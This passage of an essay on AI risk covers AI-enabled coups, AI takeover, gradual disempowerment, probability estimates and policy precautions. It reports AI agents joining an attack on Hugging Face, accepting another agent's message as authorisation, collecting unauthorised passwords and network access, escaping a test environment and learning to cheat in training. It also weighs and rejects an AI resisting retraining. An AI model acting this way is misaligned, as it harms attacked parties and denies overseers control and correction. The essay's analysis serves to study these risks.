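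Refusing unlawful orders also requires the AI to judge what is lawful, which can be difficult. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be president and give the AI opposite orders. If it obeys one, it has helped to choose the president, and if it obeys neither, the country may have no working army. Human soldiers face the same problem, but thousands of them decide separately, so one person's mistake rarely determines the outcome. Copies of a single model, however, might all make the same mistake at once.

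A country cannot depend on current AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Few of the OpenAI agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and one accepted another agent's message as authorisation. A coup plotter could easily supply a more convincing document.

A usurper who controls training could train the AI to stop refusing orders. The AI could prevent this by resisting retraining, but then honest developers could not correct it either, and correction is their main protection if its goals turn out to be wrong. It seems better for people to guard the training process, for instance by requiring several independent institutions to approve any change to a military system. The AI could then accept correction without obeying any single official who gained access to it.

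Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no commander could seize power alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that dividing control over AI helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering. Suppose the courts could order company A to shut down the army's AI, parliament could ask company B to restore an older version, and police using B's systems could arrest the plotters. Anyone who controlled both companies could block all three remedies.

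Measures to prevent an AI takeover can make it easier for a few people to take power. A government worried about a takeover might allow only one closely guarded project to build the strongest systems. That would leave fewer places from which an AI could escape, but it would give whoever ran the project the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. In 2008, Caplan gave a broader warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government that turns totalitarian. His warning is a good reason to ask who will hold any emergency powers and how those people will lose them, though it doesn't show that the fears are exaggerated.

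### Whether people are the greater danger

Some critics think people using AI are a more realistic threat than AI acting for itself. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) expects that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value human existence. If it did attack, people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs. Franzen sees a much higher risk that people will train AI for destructive missions or use it to oppress and kill others.

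The claim about intelligence is the weak part of this argument, because intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Friendly AIs might help defend humanity, but only if they were about as capable as the attacker and people could still trust them. Franzen's fear of other people doesn't depend on either claim, since many people in history would have used such a tool.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, give a stronger reason based on timing. They argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help will be far more likely, at a much earlier stage, to cause any harm that a rogue AI might cause. This is plausible for seizing power, because an AI on its own would have to acquire the money, legal authority and weapons that a president already has. They also suspect that regulation proposed by AI company leaders would cement those leaders' power.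 However, an earlier danger is not necessarily a greater one, and later systems might not need a human partner.

The two dangers can combine, because someone who seizes power through AI may then lose it to the AI. A plotter has to give the systems weapons and access to government computers, and remove the people who could interfere. Secrecy makes this riskier, since the plotter can't ask outside experts to check whether the AI is loyal. If the AI took a country and handed it over as instructed, that would be some evidence of loyalty, but an AI with other plans might do the same and wait if it still needed the ruler's authority.

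Human guards have sometimes overthrown the rulers they protected. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, who ruled for nine weeks. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research on why rulers both need and fear their armed forces, and adds that AI makes a state more capable but leaves its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A modern ruler might face the same danger from a company that could alter the army's AI, or from the AI itself.

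This reply is convincing only if alignment is unreliable. If AI systems obey the usurper, the usurper stays in power and everyone else depends on that person's goodwill. If they don't, the coup could lead to an AI takeover, and the ruler would already have dismissed the soldiers and officials who might have resisted it.

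## Estimates of likelihood and the precautions each outcome calls for

A government with limited money and attention has to divide its effort among preventing coups, AI takeovers, a slow loss of influence and attacks on the internet. Knowing how likely each one is would help, but most published estimates combine several outcomes in a single number.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming all the claims before it are true. This makes its estimate easier to examine than most.

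| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems do seek such power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
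| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent

Carlsmith published this figure in April 2021, calling it highly unstable, and by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10 percent. Faster progress in AI alone could not justify the higher figure. The product would rise only to about 8 percent if the first claim were certain, and to just under 10 percent if the first two were. An estimate above 10 percent therefore requires a higher probability for at least one of the later claims, about what the systems would do and whether people could stop them.

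The result is very sensitive to those later claims. Keeping Carlsmith's other estimates, someone who agrees with MIRI about alignment might double both of the 40 percent figures and get about 21 percent, while someone who trusts developers and governments more might halve them and get 1.3 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make the result too low. Few people like to give a forecast much above 90 percent, and someone who is 90 percent sure of each of six claims ends up only 53 percent sure of the conclusion. Carlsmith added an appendix about such problems. The estimate also covers only one route to catastrophe, so an estimate of the total risk would have to include coups and gradual disempowerment by obedient systems.

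Carlsmith's calculation also includes an estimate for an intermediate outcome, which the headline figure leaves out. The first four claims together have a probability of 13.5 percent. In 60 percent of those cases the damage does not grow into permanent disempowerment, which implies about an 8 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster that stops short of it. This is more likely than the catastrophe. In Carlsmith's description, AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, after which people contain them and governments respond with new laws. People might also end up sharing power with systems they could not remove, though Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would be stable if the systems had long-term goals.

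The last two claims do not separate extinction from survival without power. Carlsmith, like Ord, counts more than extinction as an existential catastrophe. Extinction, life in a sealed building and life under a kind guardian would all count as permanent disempowerment, and the 95 percent applies to all of them together. If Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, Carlsmith's original 5 percent splits into roughly a 1.3 percent chance of extinction and a nearly 4 percent chance that people survive without power.

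### What surveys and personal estimates combine

Surveys of experts also combine different outcomes into one estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. A researcher who answered 5 percent might have been thinking almost entirely of extinction or almost entirely of people living under machines.

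Other respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. Their median answer was 10 percent, twice as high, even though this is only one way AI could cause them and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual was being inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference between 5 and 10 percent in such surveys is too small to support strong conclusions.

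The survey asked how much concern some intermediate outcomes deserved, rather than how likely they were. Seventy-three percent of respondents said authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same of worsening inequality. These figures can't be compared with the 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, since people may worry about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

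The answers are also becoming dated. Researchers rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. Less than three years after they answered, OpenAI's agents were collecting passwords and network access that nobody had given them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same combined question to an audience at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. The survey also worded the question slightly differently and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

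Personal estimates can be even harder to interpret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's list of "p(doom)" (probability of doom) figures as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but the Wikipedia definition it quotes covers any existentially catastrophic outcome. The 50 percent listed for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton could therefore be his estimate of extinction through loss of control or of any existential catastrophe.

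Hubinger's September estimate of more than 10 percent is clearer. It resembles Carlsmith's revised figure but is a much stronger claim, because it covers only extinction within a decade. If a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, and nothing else did, a 10 percent chance of extinction would require a 40 percent chance of a takeover within ten years. Hubinger may think a larger share of takeovers would lead to extinction. In the statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Coxon predicts systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power, but gives no probability. Both men have seen more of the technology than most critics have, which is a reason to take them seriously, but nobody else can check their personal judgements.

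A more useful survey would ask separately how likely humans are to go extinct and how likely they are to survive but permanently lose power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* already defines these as distinct outcomes. A third question could cover the chance that a small group uses AI to take power.

### Limits on capability

The precautions also differ in which outcomes they prevent. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each would help if it worked as intended.

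| Precaution | Contained emergency | AI takeover | Gradual loss of influence | Rule by a few people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | Some help | Strong help | Buys time | Worse if a few are exempt |
| Ability to halt systems | Strong help | Helps until AI can evade it | Little help once people depend on AI | Depends on who can use it |
| Tools instead of agents | Strong help | Strong help | Some help | Little help |
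| Societal resilience | Strong help | Little help | Helps if people keep their skills | Some help |
| Checks on concentrated power | Can delay the response | Some help | Some help | Strong help |

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

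They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss in predicting text. If the average loss per word is *L*, the perplexity is e^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next word as someone guessing among four equally likely ones, so lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a few days earlier.

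Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. The third drawback is especially worrying for anyone concerned about takeover, because OpenAI's research model had picked up some of its habit of cheating during reinforcement learning.

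In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52 percent as fast as among the best downloadable models. If this held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

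A perplexity limit may still be better than a limit on computing power alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who argued that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If so, a company could build a stronger model without using more computing power.

Limits on AI capability help most against takeover, because an AI only slightly better than people is less likely to gain a decisive advantage. They help much less with the other outcomes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already capable enough to cause an emergency, and a bank can replace its loan officers with AI that is far from superintelligent. For a president planning a coup, an AI's obedience would matter more than its intelligence. And if governments exempted their own military projects, the limits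 would give them a lead over everyone else.

Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 9 percent in 14 days and 30 percent in six weeks. The delays are small, but two weeks could be enough to find a serious fault in a model before it spread to later ones.

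### Switches and tools

The ability to halt AI systems would help most in an emergency. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and said that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. So a company can stop when it knows something is wrong, but OpenAI's failure in July was that it did not know there was a problem.

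An off switch works only on computers its owner controls. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. No single company could turn these off. Carlsmith mentions a worse case, in which an AI has made so many copies of itself that destroying them all would require something like shutting down the internet. A switch is little use against passive loss of control even when it works, as in the example of the council that depended on its food system. A switch could also help someone seize power if it let one official halt everyone's systems except the government's.

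The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be extremely useful and still be a tool. For instance, a program could be superhuman at designing drugs without being able to run a company or choose its own projects.

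Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Developers would be strictly liable for any harm caused by systems that combined all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. The strongest systems would also need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone built them.

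Aguirre's plan addresses takeover earlier than an off switch does, because a system with no goals beyond its task has no reason to resist being turned off. But as with Drexler's separate services, whoever connects the tools and lets them run unsupervised gains a competitive advantage. Aguirre does propose combining tools into larger systems, though under human oversight.

Tools could still displace people, and a dictator could use surveillance software that has no autonomy. Aguirre recognises concentrated power as a separate danger and suggests public and non-profit development and sharing the profits more widely. For anyone worried about rule by a few people, these measures would matter as much as the caps. The caps would also need safeguards, because whoever controlled the locks in the chips could shut out their rivals.

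### Resilience and checks on power

Limits on a few companies will not cover every system. OpenAI expects models developed around the world, including ones anyone can download, to approach today's frontier. Brockman has therefore described a "defenders window", a limited period in which the strongest AI can help people protect themselves before attackers have something similar. Resilience means using that period to make society harder to damage and quicker to recover.

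*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plans after a cyberattack on its work and pensions ministry in November 2026. It lists a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend security rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. These measures would help whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped AI agent, but they would do little against a superintelligence that already held power.

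Resilience against a slow loss of influence would call for different precautions. A city might keep enough human planners to run its food supply and have them do so for a week each year. This would also give the city some protection against a ruler who controlled the AI, because it could refuse an order without going hungry. Some defences can increase AI's influence. Britain is also paying for AI-powered cyber defences, which may stop attacks but give AI more access to the networks people depend on.

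Checks on concentrated power, such as requiring several institutions to approve changes to a military AI, are the main protection against a coup, but they can delay the response to an emergency. One of the agents at OpenAI gave the others six minutes to join an attack, and no court or parliament could approve a response in that time. A sensible rule would let a single engineer on duty stop a system but require several independent bodies to agree before anyone restarted or retrained it. However, giving more institutions access to a powerful model still creates more places from which someone could steal it.

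### An international promise of human control

Countries may hesitate to adopt any of this alone. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. As the Prime Minister's Office describes them, its four guardrails would mean that:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
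- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

The guardrails on reporting and inspection would help most with emergencies and early signs of a takeover. OpenAI missed several warnings in the weeks before July, and an outside inspector might have asked about them. The promise that people can step in could also apply to gradual disempowerment, if governments read it as a duty to keep intervention practical. A right to switch off a system that a country can't function without would meet the wording of the promise but wouldn't make intervention practical.

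The compact seems to protect least against rule by a few people. Burnham said that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, but the G20 includes unelected governments. The independent checks apply to developers and would not protect citizens from a government whose AI did exactly what that government wanted.

A government that signed the compact in good faith might not know how to keep its promise of control, unless it also agreed not to build systems it could not control. Britain's own AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

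### Whether to slow down or strengthen institutions

People who agree that the risk is very uncertain still draw opposite conclusions. Some see uncertainty as a reason to slow down. If waiting proves unnecessary, people can speed up again, but they can't undo extinction. Axios quotes Pachocki as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that AI workers asked the US government in July to help build a plan for a slowdown. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities of the public, when asked, want slower and more careful development.

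Others would rather strengthen institutions. OpenAI describes a school of thought, close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, that expects society to have time to adapt through ordinary public policy. On this view, broad restrictions on development would delay medicines and other benefits to prevent something that may never happen, while better courts, inspectors and security would be useful in almost any future. Restrictions can also outlast their justification. Carlsmith thinks the reaction to nuclear accidents in countries such as the United States plausibly did more harm than good because it reduced the use of nuclear power.

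Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives depends partly on the risk of extinction and how much the delay would reduce it, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay leads to 6 million more deaths, and suppose the delay reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 1 percent, the delay saves 8 million lives on average out of a population of 8 billion. If the risk is 20 percent, it saves 160 million. But if the delay reduces the risk by only a hundredth, it saves between 0.8 million and 16 million, and the case for waiting is no longer clear.

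People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about slowing down, because they disagree about how much a delay would reduce it. During an extra year, researchers might learn to monitor AI systems properly, or less careful developers might catch up. The calculation also counts only deaths, so it can't be used to work out how much delay would be worthwhile to avoid permanent rule by a kind AI or a human dictator, since nobody need die early under either.

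*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed about what pace of AI progress would be best. About 35 percent would be most optimistic about humanity's future if progress slowed, and 38 percent if it sped up. But 70 percent wanted society to give safety research higher priority.

The two approaches often depend on each other. Institutions learn from failures, and Carlsmith points out that fast progress leaves them less time to do so. People have restrained technologies before, including human cloning, partly because they had time to decide against them. A slowdown in turn requires inspectors who can tell whether companies are complying and courts that can stop the inspectors from abusing their power. The approaches conflict when a slowdown puts the strongest AI under the control of one government or company. Concentrating control this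 way might be justified to prevent an imminent takeover, but it would be dangerous when the aim is to prevent a coup.
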